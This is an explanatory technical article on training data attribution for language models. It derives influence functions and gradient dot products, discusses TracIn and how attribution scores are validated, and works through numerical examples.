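# Gradient dot products as estimates of training-data influence in language models

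## What training data attribution asks and how its answers are checked

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training data. An attribution method gives each item in the training set a score for its effect on a particular output of the model. Researchers use the scores to debug models, find mislabelled data and choose what to train on next. Some also hope to use them to work out what developers owe to the people who wrote the training text.

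Most practical attribution scores for large language models are computed from gradients. The best known is the influence function, a statistical approximation of the effect of giving one training item slightly more or less weight. The gradient dot product keeps only the two gradients from that formula, so it takes much less compute. "Attribution" covers several different questions, and whether the simpler score is good enough depends on which one a researcher wants to answer.

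### A model, a document and a question

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1.

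The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent trains the model by computing the gradient on a small batch of training examples, moving every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times. The learning rate scales the size of each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of training. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a long run over a huge general collection of text, and then fine-tune the resulting checkpoint by training it further on a smaller, more specific set. Most attribution experiments use fine-tuning or small models because those runs are practical to repeat.

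For example, the training example z could be a short encyclopedia entry containing the sentence "Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1878", and the query q could be the prompt "The physicist Lise Meitner was born in the city of" with the answer "Vienna". The loss on q is low when the model gives "Vienna" a high probability. A positive score for z on q means that training on the entry lowers this loss, and a negative score means that it raises the loss.

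### Three questions about one document

Someone who asks whether the entry is the reason for the answer "Vienna" may mean any of three things.

One measure of influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the loss on q when the model's developers retrain it without the training entry z. The starting parameters and the order of the data are usually random, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and researchers normally average the effect over several runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that this average describes how a newly trained model would tend to behave without the entry, not how a particular existing model would have behaved.

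Another is historical influence, the effect that z had on q through the updates of the actual training run. The model trained on z at certain steps, which moved the parameters, and later steps built on that movement or partly undid it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as assigning credit to z for how much the loss on q changed when the model took a step on z, rather than imagining a different training set.

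The remaining question is how the finished model would respond to a small amount of further training on z. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) call this sensitivity in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They also relate each question to what the investigator has access to. Measuring leave-one-out effects requires the training procedure, so that it can be run again, and tracing the history requires checkpoints or other records from the run. Sensitivity requires only the final model and the data, so it is the only one of the three that an outsider who has downloaded someone else's model can still study.

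The answers can differ widely for the same document. Suppose that fifty differently worded entries in the training set give Meitner's birthplace. Each entry's leave-one-out effect is close to zero, because the other forty-nine remain when it is removed. Yet if one of them came first in training, the step on it may have cut the loss on q from 4 to 2, so its history would show a large effect. By the end of training, the model may give "Vienna" a probability of 0.99. The loss is then about 0.01, so another step on the entry can hardly lower it, and the sensitivity is small. Conversely, a document that was never in the training set has no history in the run, but the finished model may be highly sensitive to it.

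### Retraining on random subsets

Researchers usually check attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It tests whether the scores predict how the model's output on a query changes when the training set changes. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and trains a new model on each. For each subset, the predicted output is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many queries.

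A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Imagine a training set of four documents. Document A is the Meitner entry, with a score of +3. Document B, an article about students of the University of Vienna, has +1, and document C, a football report, has 0. Document D describes Meitner's decades in Berlin, and its score is −1, since it makes "Berlin" a likelier answer. The researcher trains on three subsets of two documents each and measures the loss on q. (All the numbers are invented.)

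| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured loss on q | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |

Rank 1 goes to the lowest loss, and so to the highest sum. With n subsets and a difference d between the two ranks of each subset, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The differences here are 0, −1 and 1, so their squares add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A perfect ordering would give 1 and a reversed one −1. But we learn almost nothing from three subsets, since a random ordering scores 0.5 or more half the time. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained five models on each subset. That makes 500 training runs for one experiment, which is why LDS results come from small models or short fine-tuning runs.

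Retraining on the same subset gives a different loss each time, and this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates the size of this effect. Let λ be the variance from retraining on the same subset divided by the variance from changing the subset, and let R be the number of models trained per subset. The measured Pearson correlation is the noise-free value divided by √(1 + λ/R), and the rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. The paper estimates λ at 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and at 3.43 for an image classifier. For GPT-2, the measured correlation would be about 15% below its noise-free value with one model per subset and about 4% below with five. For the image classifier, it would still be 23% below with five.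 Two published scores for the same method are therefore comparable only if both experiments used similar numbers of reruns. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports that LDS rose for several methods as the number of reruns grew.

LDS tests a group version of the leave-one-out question, in which a large random part of the data is removed at once and the results are averaged over training runs. It depends only on order, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. It is also based on the assumption that effects add up, so it measures how useful the scores are when added together. The assumption can fail, as with the fifty Meitner entries, where removing any one does nothing but removing all fifty may have a large effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the point more generally, that training sets can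 interact in different ways and still produce the same list of individual scores.

None of this directly addresses historical influence. Ilyas and Engstrom come closest with a variant that keeps the starting parameters and the data order fixed across all retrainings. This variant compares one particular run with what that run would have produced if some data had been missing.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

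A more direct test is to delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see how much worse it does on the query. If the scores are right, performance should drop much more than it would after deleting the same amount of data at random. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored every token of a fine-tuning set for its effect on a model's performance in a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top tenth of the tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. A related measure, used in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), is the number of top-ranked examples one must delete before the model's answer flips.

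Like LDS, this test measures the effect of removing training examples. It covers only the top of the ranking, where most users look, so it can't show whether the middle or bottom is in the right order. It also measures the combined effect of the deleted examples, so even when that effect is large, some of them may have contributed nothing.

Neither kind of retraining is feasible for full pretraining. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with a model of 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text. They used a "tail-patch" step, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. This test is informative and takes little compute, but it measures the finished model's sensitivity to the document.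 A good result does not establish what would have happened if the document had been left out of training.

Wei and colleagues propose a more careful test of sensitivity. They train the final model somewhat further on the whole training set, separately train it further without z, and average the difference in output over several random orders of the data. They compare the two runs because few large models have fully converged, so further training changes the output even with z included.

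### Retrieving a known source

The third kind of check treats attribution as a search problem. The researcher ensures that the model could have learned a fact only from certain documents, then counts how many of those documents the method ranks near the top. Akyürek and colleagues built the first such benchmark for language models by finding facts that a pretrained model could not yet complete and fine-tuning it on sentences that state them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts, such as a function with a made-up name that always returns the same value, so that no earlier text can have supplied the answer.

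Two numbers summarise the outcome. Recall at k is the share of the true source documents that appear among the k highest-ranked documents. Precision at k is the share of those k documents that are true sources. If four documents state Meitner's birthplace and three of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 3/4 and precision at 10 is 3/10. Definitions vary a little. Chang and colleagues use a less strict one, counting a fact as found if at least one supporting document is in the top ten. Many papers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first true source, averaged over queries.

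The usual baseline is BM25, a standard text-search method. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words, so "Meitner" counts for far more than "city". BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it beats gradient-based methods on many of these tests, often by a wide margin. In one test from *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, BM25 had a recall at 50 of 0.78 on a model with a billion parameters. The gradient dot product reached 0.11, and a score with a full curvature correction reached 0.13.

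A document that states a fact need not be what caused the model to answer correctly, so this result does not necessarily mean that gradients are worse for attribution. On the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that their gradient-based method, TRAK, was worse than BM25 at finding statements of the facts but much better at finding what the model depended on. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, against 0.42 for TRAK. They then deleted documents and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the queries fell by 10% without BM25's picks, by 12% without the sentences that actually state the facts, and by 34% without TRAK's picks.

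This can happen in several ways. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model can infer a birthplace in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, and that fine-tuning may add little when the pretrained model could already almost produce the answer. Park and colleagues add that a model may learn a pattern of wording from sentences about other people or countries.

Researchers can check whether a model learned a fact from its supposed source before they test whether attribution methods find that source. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on full and filtered versions of Wikipedia. The filter removed sentences that name both halves of a fact, such as a capital and its country, and, for rarer names, sentences with only one half. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The retrieval test used only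 the 261 facts that the full model had learned and the filtered one had not. Precision at 10 was still at most 26% on Wikipedia. For one of the better methods, about two thirds of the top ten sentences named only one half of the fact. A retrieval test marks these as errors, though some of them may well have helped the model reach the answer.

If a model knows an invented fact, it must have learned it from the training documents that state the fact, but any single one of those documents may not have been needed. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, up to fifty documents teach the same fact. BM25, which matches words, also does well in these experiments because the invented names appear in both the query and the right documents. A method can therefore achieve high recall by matching words alone, and a retraining test is needed to show that its scores reflect anything about the model's training.

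## The influence function and the conditions it needs

Retraining a model without each document in turn would measure every leave-one-out effect, but this would take a million runs for a training set of a million documents. The influence function estimates these effects from a single trained model, using only derivatives of the loss.

The influence function comes from statistics, where Hampel formalised it in 1974 as the "influence curve", a measure of how far an estimate moves when an infinitesimal amount of contamination enters the data, according to *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023). From 1977 onwards, Cook worked on the practical problem of finding the observations that most affect a linear regression. The datasets were small enough to compute exact answers. One example, from a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, had 24 observations and 10 parameters.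 Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, extended the method to neural networks and showed how to compute influence without writing out all the second derivatives.

### From a reweighted objective to a score

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and N for the number of training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new objective:

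J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives back θ*. Setting ε = −1/N cancels z's term in the average, which is the same as removing z from the training set.

The gradient of any smooth function is zero at its minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε must be zero too:

[∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

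The symbol ∇² stands for the Hessian, a square table with one second derivative for each pair of parameters. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. At ε = 0 the bracket reduces to H, the Hessian of the average training loss at θ*, and the last term is the gradient g_z. Solving for the parameter change gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z.

By the chain rule, the loss on the query q changes at the rate g_q · dθ/dε = −g_q · H⁻¹ g_z. Extra weight on a helpful document lowers the loss, so dropping the minus sign gives a score that is positive for helpful documents:

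influence of z on q = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z.

Dividing the score by N gives the predicted rise in the loss on q when z is removed. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so helpful examples have negative scores in their notation. They describe H⁻¹ as accounting for the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would hardly raise the loss on the rest of the data, z can shift them a long way in that direction.

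For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out. Koh and Liang instead solve for the vector v = H⁻¹g_q. One of their methods, known as LiSSA, starts from v = g_q and repeats the update v ← g_q + v − Hv, which stops changing v once Hv = g_q. The loss has to be scaled down first for the updates to converge. Each update needs only the product Hv, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient and can be estimated from a random training example instead of the whole dataset. The score of any training example is then a single dot product, v · g_z.

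### Removing 10 from a mean

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the four numbers. The minimum is at θ* = 4. Each term has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1, and the gradient of the loss on 10 is g_z = 4 − 10 = −6. Removing 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so the influence function predicts a change of

(−H⁻¹ g_z) × ε = 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5.

The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true change is −2.

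The gap arises because the derivation evaluates the bracket at ε = 0. The full bracket is the curvature that remains after z is removed. Here that is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, because the number 10 contributed a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2. In this model, removing a share s of the data changes the estimate by 1/(1 − s) times the predicted amount. The correction is negligible when removing one document in a million, but removing half of the data changes the estimate by twice the predicted amount.

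The last step, from parameters to the loss on a query, is also a straight-line approximation. Suppose the query is a new observation of 3, with loss ½(θ − 3)². At θ = 4 its loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The influence score of the number 10 is therefore 1 × 1 × (−6) = −6, and the predicted change in loss from removing it is −6/4 = −1.5. That would make the loss −1, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative. The actual loss stays at 0.5, because removing the number moves θ from 4 to 2, and both values are 1 away from the observation.

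### How language models break the conditions

The derivation requires θ* to be a true minimum of the training loss, H to be positive definite, and the change in weight to be small.

Language models are rarely at a minimum of their training loss. Developers stop pretraining when the planned computation runs out, and at that point the gradient of the average loss, g, is not zero. Koh and Liang examine this case with a single Newton step, which moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic that matches the loss's current slope and curvature. After reweighting z, the step is approximately −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹g_z. Only the second term depends on z, so the formula can still distinguish between documents near a minimum. But retraining produces both movements, and the first, which comes from extra training, can be much larger than the second, which comes from leaving out one document.

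A Hessian is positive definite when the loss curves upwards in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H divides the gradient's component in each of these directions by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is impossible if that eigenvalue is zero. If the model above stored its estimate as the sum of two parameters, a + b, raising a and lowering b by the same amount would change nothing, so the curvature in that direction would be zero. With 10 removed, any pair with a + b = 2 would be equally good, so the new parameters would have no single correct value. Neural networks with more parameters than they need have many such directions, and away from a minimum they can also have directions in which the loss curves downwards. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the original formula as undefined for such networks.

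The condition of a small reweighting is harder to meet for a group of documents than for a single one. People often ask about groups, such as all the books by one author, and computing the linear datamodeling score involves removing half of the data at once. In the example of the mean, every group of the same size gets the same correction factor, so the correction doesn't change their ranking. With many parameters the ranking can change, because groups differ in how much curvature they supply in each direction. A single document is a tiny share of a language model's training data, but it may still supply most of the curvature in some direction, for example if it is the only text that mentions a particular name. Removing it then changes H a great deal in that direction, however large the training set.

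The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner and found that the formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and damping

Because of these failures, practical methods replace the Hessian with a matrix that is always safe to invert. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, start by splitting the Hessian in two. A language model turns its parameters into outputs, one number for each possible next token, and the loss function turns the outputs into a loss. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and let Cᵢ be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

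H = G + R, where G = (1/N) Σ Jᵢᵀ Cᵢ Jᵢ.

G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains the curvature of the loss function but treats the network as linear. The remainder R contains the curvature of the network, with each output's second derivatives multiplied by the slope of the loss in that output. The usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, is convex in the outputs, so G never has negative eigenvalues, and any negative curvature in H must come from R.

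Dropping R has little effect if the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, since the slopes are then close to zero, or if the network is very wide, since it then behaves almost linearly in its parameters during training. Models can't predict every token of ordinary text almost perfectly, although errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in the average. Hong and colleagues warn that R may hold useful information, and that researchers adopted G largely for its stability in training rather than for attribution.

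The Fisher matrix is the average of the gradient multiplied by itself (g gᵀ), with the answer drawn at random from the model's own predictions. For cross-entropy, it equals G. Suppose a model with a single output gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to that output is −0.1 if the answer is "Vienna" and 0.9 if it is not. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the second derivative of the loss, 0.9 × (1 − 0.9). Some methods instead use the actual answers from the training text. The resulting matrix, the empirical Fisher, takes less work to compute but generally differs from the Fisher matrix. In this example, its value is 0.01 if the answer in the text is "Vienna".

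G can still have eigenvalues of zero, so researchers add a positive constant d to all of them, which is called damping. The resulting matrix, G + dI, where I is the identity matrix, always has an inverse. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of (d/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the objective, which discourages the parameters from moving far from θ*. In the model with two parameters a and b, the eigenvalues 2 and 0 become 2 + d and d, and the predicted change in the estimate becomes −3/(2 + d). This prediction is unique, but its magnitude shrinks as d grows, from 1.43 at d = 0.1 to 1 at d = 1. In a larger model, damping can also change which documents rank highest.

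*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a layer-by-layer approximation of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, called EK-FAC, that makes inversion possible. Koh and Liang had used damping on its own, with d = 0.01, for an image classifier of 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum. Over the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

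### The fragility dispute

That result did not hold for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first used the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and a network with one hidden layer of five units, small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation with a little damping was 0.51. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 units, and it was lower for deeper networks.

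Their image classifiers showed a similar pattern. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, it was below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted whether retraining was reliable at that scale. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes through the data, with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of leaving out one photograph.

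In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with the network, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the estimates did not get significantly worse as it grew. Epifano and colleagues also criticised rank correlation, showing that it could be about 0.85 both when the predictions matched the true changes and when they were far off. They also criticised retraining from the finished model instead of from scratch. On handwritten digits, the test loss jumped about during this retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum that the formula describes.

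The repetitions are good evidence that the effect of network size on Iris was overstated. But Epifano and colleagues also got poor correlations for the larger networks and could not establish why. Their criticism of rank correlation matters less to users who only want to know which documents rank highest. Neither paper tested a language model, so the dispute is now mainly of historical interest.

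### The question that the damped formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had by then proposed a different explanation. They argued that the practical formula is a good estimate of something other than the leave-one-out effect, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

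(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (d/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The last term is the damping penalty. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs on training example i have moved from their old values. It is the loss at the new outputs minus the value predicted by a linear approximation of the loss at the old outputs. For cross-entropy, it depends only on the old and new probabilities. If the model gave "Vienna" 0.9 and "Berlin" 0.1 before, and now gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037, whichever answer the training text contains.

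Both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, so θˢ minimises this objective when ε = 0, even if training stopped early. The derivation is otherwise unchanged, with G + dI in place of H. *Steering by Influence* points out that G is exact here, not an approximation. The remainder R disappears because it multiplies the slope of the divergence with respect to the outputs, and that slope is zero at θˢ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same construction to meet the conditions of the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that θ(ε) exists and changes smoothly with ε.

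The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if z counted for slightly less while the model's predictions on the training data and its parameters stayed close to their current values. This is closer to the finished model's sensitivity to z than to the effect of leaving z out from the start.

Bae and colleagues measured the distance between leave-one-out retraining and the practical formula in five stages:

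- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting parameters and retraining from the finished model. A network with many equally good minima may end up at a different one in each case.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergence, which takes out the effect of simply training for longer.
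- The linearisation error comes from using a straight-line approximation to the PBRF.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse approximately, in this case with LiSSA.

They call the first three "gaps" because each is the difference between the answers to two questions, whereas the linearisation and solver errors are mistakes in answering a single question. For each model, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much the network's outputs on the training data changed at each stage.

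| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

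The models have different outputs, so the values can be compared within a row but not between rows. Logistic regression meets all the conditions and shows no mismatch to three decimal places. For the neural networks, nearly all of the distance comes from the three gaps. The large warm-start gaps conflict with Basu and colleagues' finding that retraining from the finished model gave much the same result as retraining from scratch.

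Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones for five image classifiers. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with those of the PBRF. The formula agrees with the PBRF partly because they designed the PBRF to be what the formula approximates. This agreement shows that the linearisation and the solver work well, but it doesn't make the scores any better at predicting leave-one-out effects. Sindlinger and colleagues count this among the theoretical weaknesses of influence functions, because the repairs that make the formula usable also move it away from the effect that users assume it measures.

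Bae and colleagues reply that many uses do not depend on the exact leave-one-out effect. They gave random labels to a tenth of a set of handwritten digits, then used the PBRF to rank the images for checking. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels. They also argue that the non-convergence gap is a flaw of retraining, because someone asking about one document does not want the effect of extra training included.

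Another of their experiments supports this by comparing further training with and without z, much as Wei and colleagues later proposed for measuring sensitivity. On four image and regression datasets, the correlation with the influence scores was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single retraining without z. Extra training therefore seems to explain much of the mismatch, although some of it may come from the randomness of retraining.

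In further tests on a small image classifier, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The formula therefore estimated its target quantity more accurately, but that quantity was further from the leave-one-out result. Removing larger groups of examples sharply increased the linearisation error.

The evidence for language models is thinner. The only language model in these experiments was the two-layer transformer, and Bae and colleagues report distances for it but no correlations with the PBRF. Its linearisation error was about a sixth of its smallest gap, whereas the error for the image classifiers in the table was close to zero.

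## The gradient dot product and the two ways to derive it

The curvature matrix is the compute-intensive part of an influence function, and leaving it out saves the most compute. The result is the gradient dot product, g_q · g_z, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query's gradient, g_q, and the training example's gradient, g_z. If g_q = (1, −2) and g_z = (3, 1), the score is 3 − 2 = 1.

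Researchers derive this formula in two ways. One treats it as a simplified influence function, which makes it a rough estimate of the leave-one-out effect. The other treats it as an estimate of the effect of a single training step on z, which it estimates quite accurately. Both derivations give the same number, so how good an estimate it is depends on which effect the researcher wants to know.

### Setting the curvature to the identity

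If H is the identity matrix I, the influence function g_q · H⁻¹ g_z becomes g_q · g_z. Sindlinger and colleagues define GradSim, one of the three methods they test, by this substitution. Any positive multiple of I gives the same ranking of documents, because it divides every score by the same positive number.

This derivation assumes that the training loss curves equally in every direction, which is false even for the model with two parameters a and b, where the curvature was 2 in one direction and 0 in another. Dividing an influence score by N gives a predicted change in loss, but the dot product loses this scale and gives only a ranking unless one knows which multiple of I to use.

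Heavy damping leads to the same formula. When d is much larger than every eigenvalue of G, the matrix G + dI is nearly equal to dI, and the damped influence function approaches g_q · g_z / d. In the PBRF, the objective that the damped formula approximates, the penalty on moving the parameters then outweighs the penalty on changing the model's predictions for the training data. The parameters that minimise the objective are approximately θˢ − (ε/d) g_z, which is the result of one gradient step on z from θˢ with a learning rate of ε/d. With enough damping, the influence function therefore approximates the effect of a training step.

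### One gradient step on the training example

The second derivation starts from that step. A model with parameters θ trains once on z by plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters to θ′ = θ − η g_z, where η is the learning rate. A Taylor expansion gives the new loss on the query:

L(q, θ′) = L(q, θ) − η g_q · g_z + (η²/2) g_z · H_q g_z + …

H_q is the Hessian of the loss on q alone. To first order, the loss falls by η g_q · g_z. Most of the error in this estimate comes from the second-order term, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

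For example, suppose the model has one parameter, θ = 1, and the query loss is θ²/2. The query's gradient and second derivative are then both 1. With a training gradient of 2 and η = 0.1, the predicted fall in loss is 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.20. The step actually moves θ from 1 to 0.8 and the loss from 0.50 to 0.32, a fall of 0.18. The second-order term, (0.01/2) × 2 × 1 × 2 = 0.02, accounts for the whole difference. With η = 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.0200 and the actual fall is 0.0198, so the relative error drops from about 11% to about 1%.

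This argument doesn't require the model to be at a minimum, a matrix to be invertible, or z to be in the training data. It also doesn't involve the curvature of the training loss, because a single step on z ends before training on the other examples can move the parameters back. H⁻¹ represents that effect in the influence function. The dot product therefore directly estimates the finished model's sensitivity to z, but it describes the leave-one-out effect only if the equal-curvature assumption holds.

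Two experiments suggest that the first-order estimate is accurate at ordinary step sizes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images over the training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.978, though the experiment used low learning rates and large batches, which make the approximation more accurate. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports a relative error generally below 10% for GPT-2, and below 4% with the second-order term included.

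### TracIn: adding up the steps of a training run

Pruthi and colleagues used the one-step estimate to build TracIn, a method for tracing a whole training run. Its idealised form assumes that the model trains on one example at a time. Each example receives credit for the fall in the query's loss at every step that used it. An invented run with four steps shows the bookkeeping:

| Step | Document used | Loss on q before | Loss on q after | Credit |
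|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meitner entry | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Football report | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | University of Vienna article | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Meitner entry | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The entry's score is 2.3, the article's is 0.6 and the football report's is −0.1. They add up to 2.8, the total fall in the loss from 4.0 to 1.2. The scores always add up to the total fall because the loss after one step is the loss before the next, so the intermediate values cancel. Influence functions don't have this property. The leave-one-out effects of the fifty entries on Meitner's birthplace are all close to zero, whereas TracIn divides the whole improvement among the documents. But each document's score includes only the immediate change at its own steps, not how that change affected later steps.

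Real training runs process many examples per step, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of single-example steps unrealistic. The loss changes once for the whole batch, and Pruthi and colleagues found no obvious way to divide the exact change among the batch's examples. The first-order estimate can be divided because the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients, so its dot product with g_q is the average of their dot products with g_q. For a batch of b examples, z's share is (η/b) g_q · g_z at each step that used it.

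Wang and colleagues derive the same terms from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players. Their second-order version adds a correction for overlap within a batch. In the one-parameter example, suppose the batch contains two copies of z and the update sums their gradients. The step moves θ from 1 to 0.6, and the loss falls by 0.32. The first-order estimate gives each copy 0.20, for a total of 0.40, which is too much. The correction lowers each copy's share to 0.16.

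The exact sum is also impractical because it needs the parameters at every step, or else the query must be known before training begins. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ g_q(θᵢ) · g_z(θᵢ).

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate in the interval before it. The formula approximates the full sum if training used every example exactly once in each interval, the learning rate stayed constant within each interval, and the gradients at the checkpoint resemble those at the step where training used z. Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the score without these assumptions, as an estimate of what would have happened if training had taken a step on z at each checkpoint. This interpretation also applies to documents that were never in the training set.

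### Keeping only the final checkpoint

With only the final checkpoint, the sum reduces to a single dot product. Using it to estimate TracIn requires much stronger assumptions, namely that the gradients at the end of training approximate those at every earlier step, and that the model trained on all documents equally often and at similar learning rates.

The gradients probably change during training, because they depend on how wrong the model is. When the loss on q is 4, the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.018, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output for "Vienna" is −0.98. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the slope is −0.01, so the query's gradient is roughly a hundred times smaller, other things being equal. This shrinks every document's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking for q by itself. But the training gradients shrink unevenly. A document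 that the model has learned well may contribute almost nothing at the end, even if the model learned the answer from it, while a document that the model still predicts badly keeps a large gradient. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples had strong positive or negative scores for many different queries, and filtered them out to find a clearer pattern.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that influence scores depend on the checkpoint used to compute them. They deliberately mislabelled a tenth of a set of small photographs, then looked for the errors among the images with the highest influence on their own loss. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs using the 30th checkpoint, and more of the mislabelled trucks using the 150th. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step TracIn scores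 than scores from the last checkpoint did. They warn that scores from the final model alone may be noisy.

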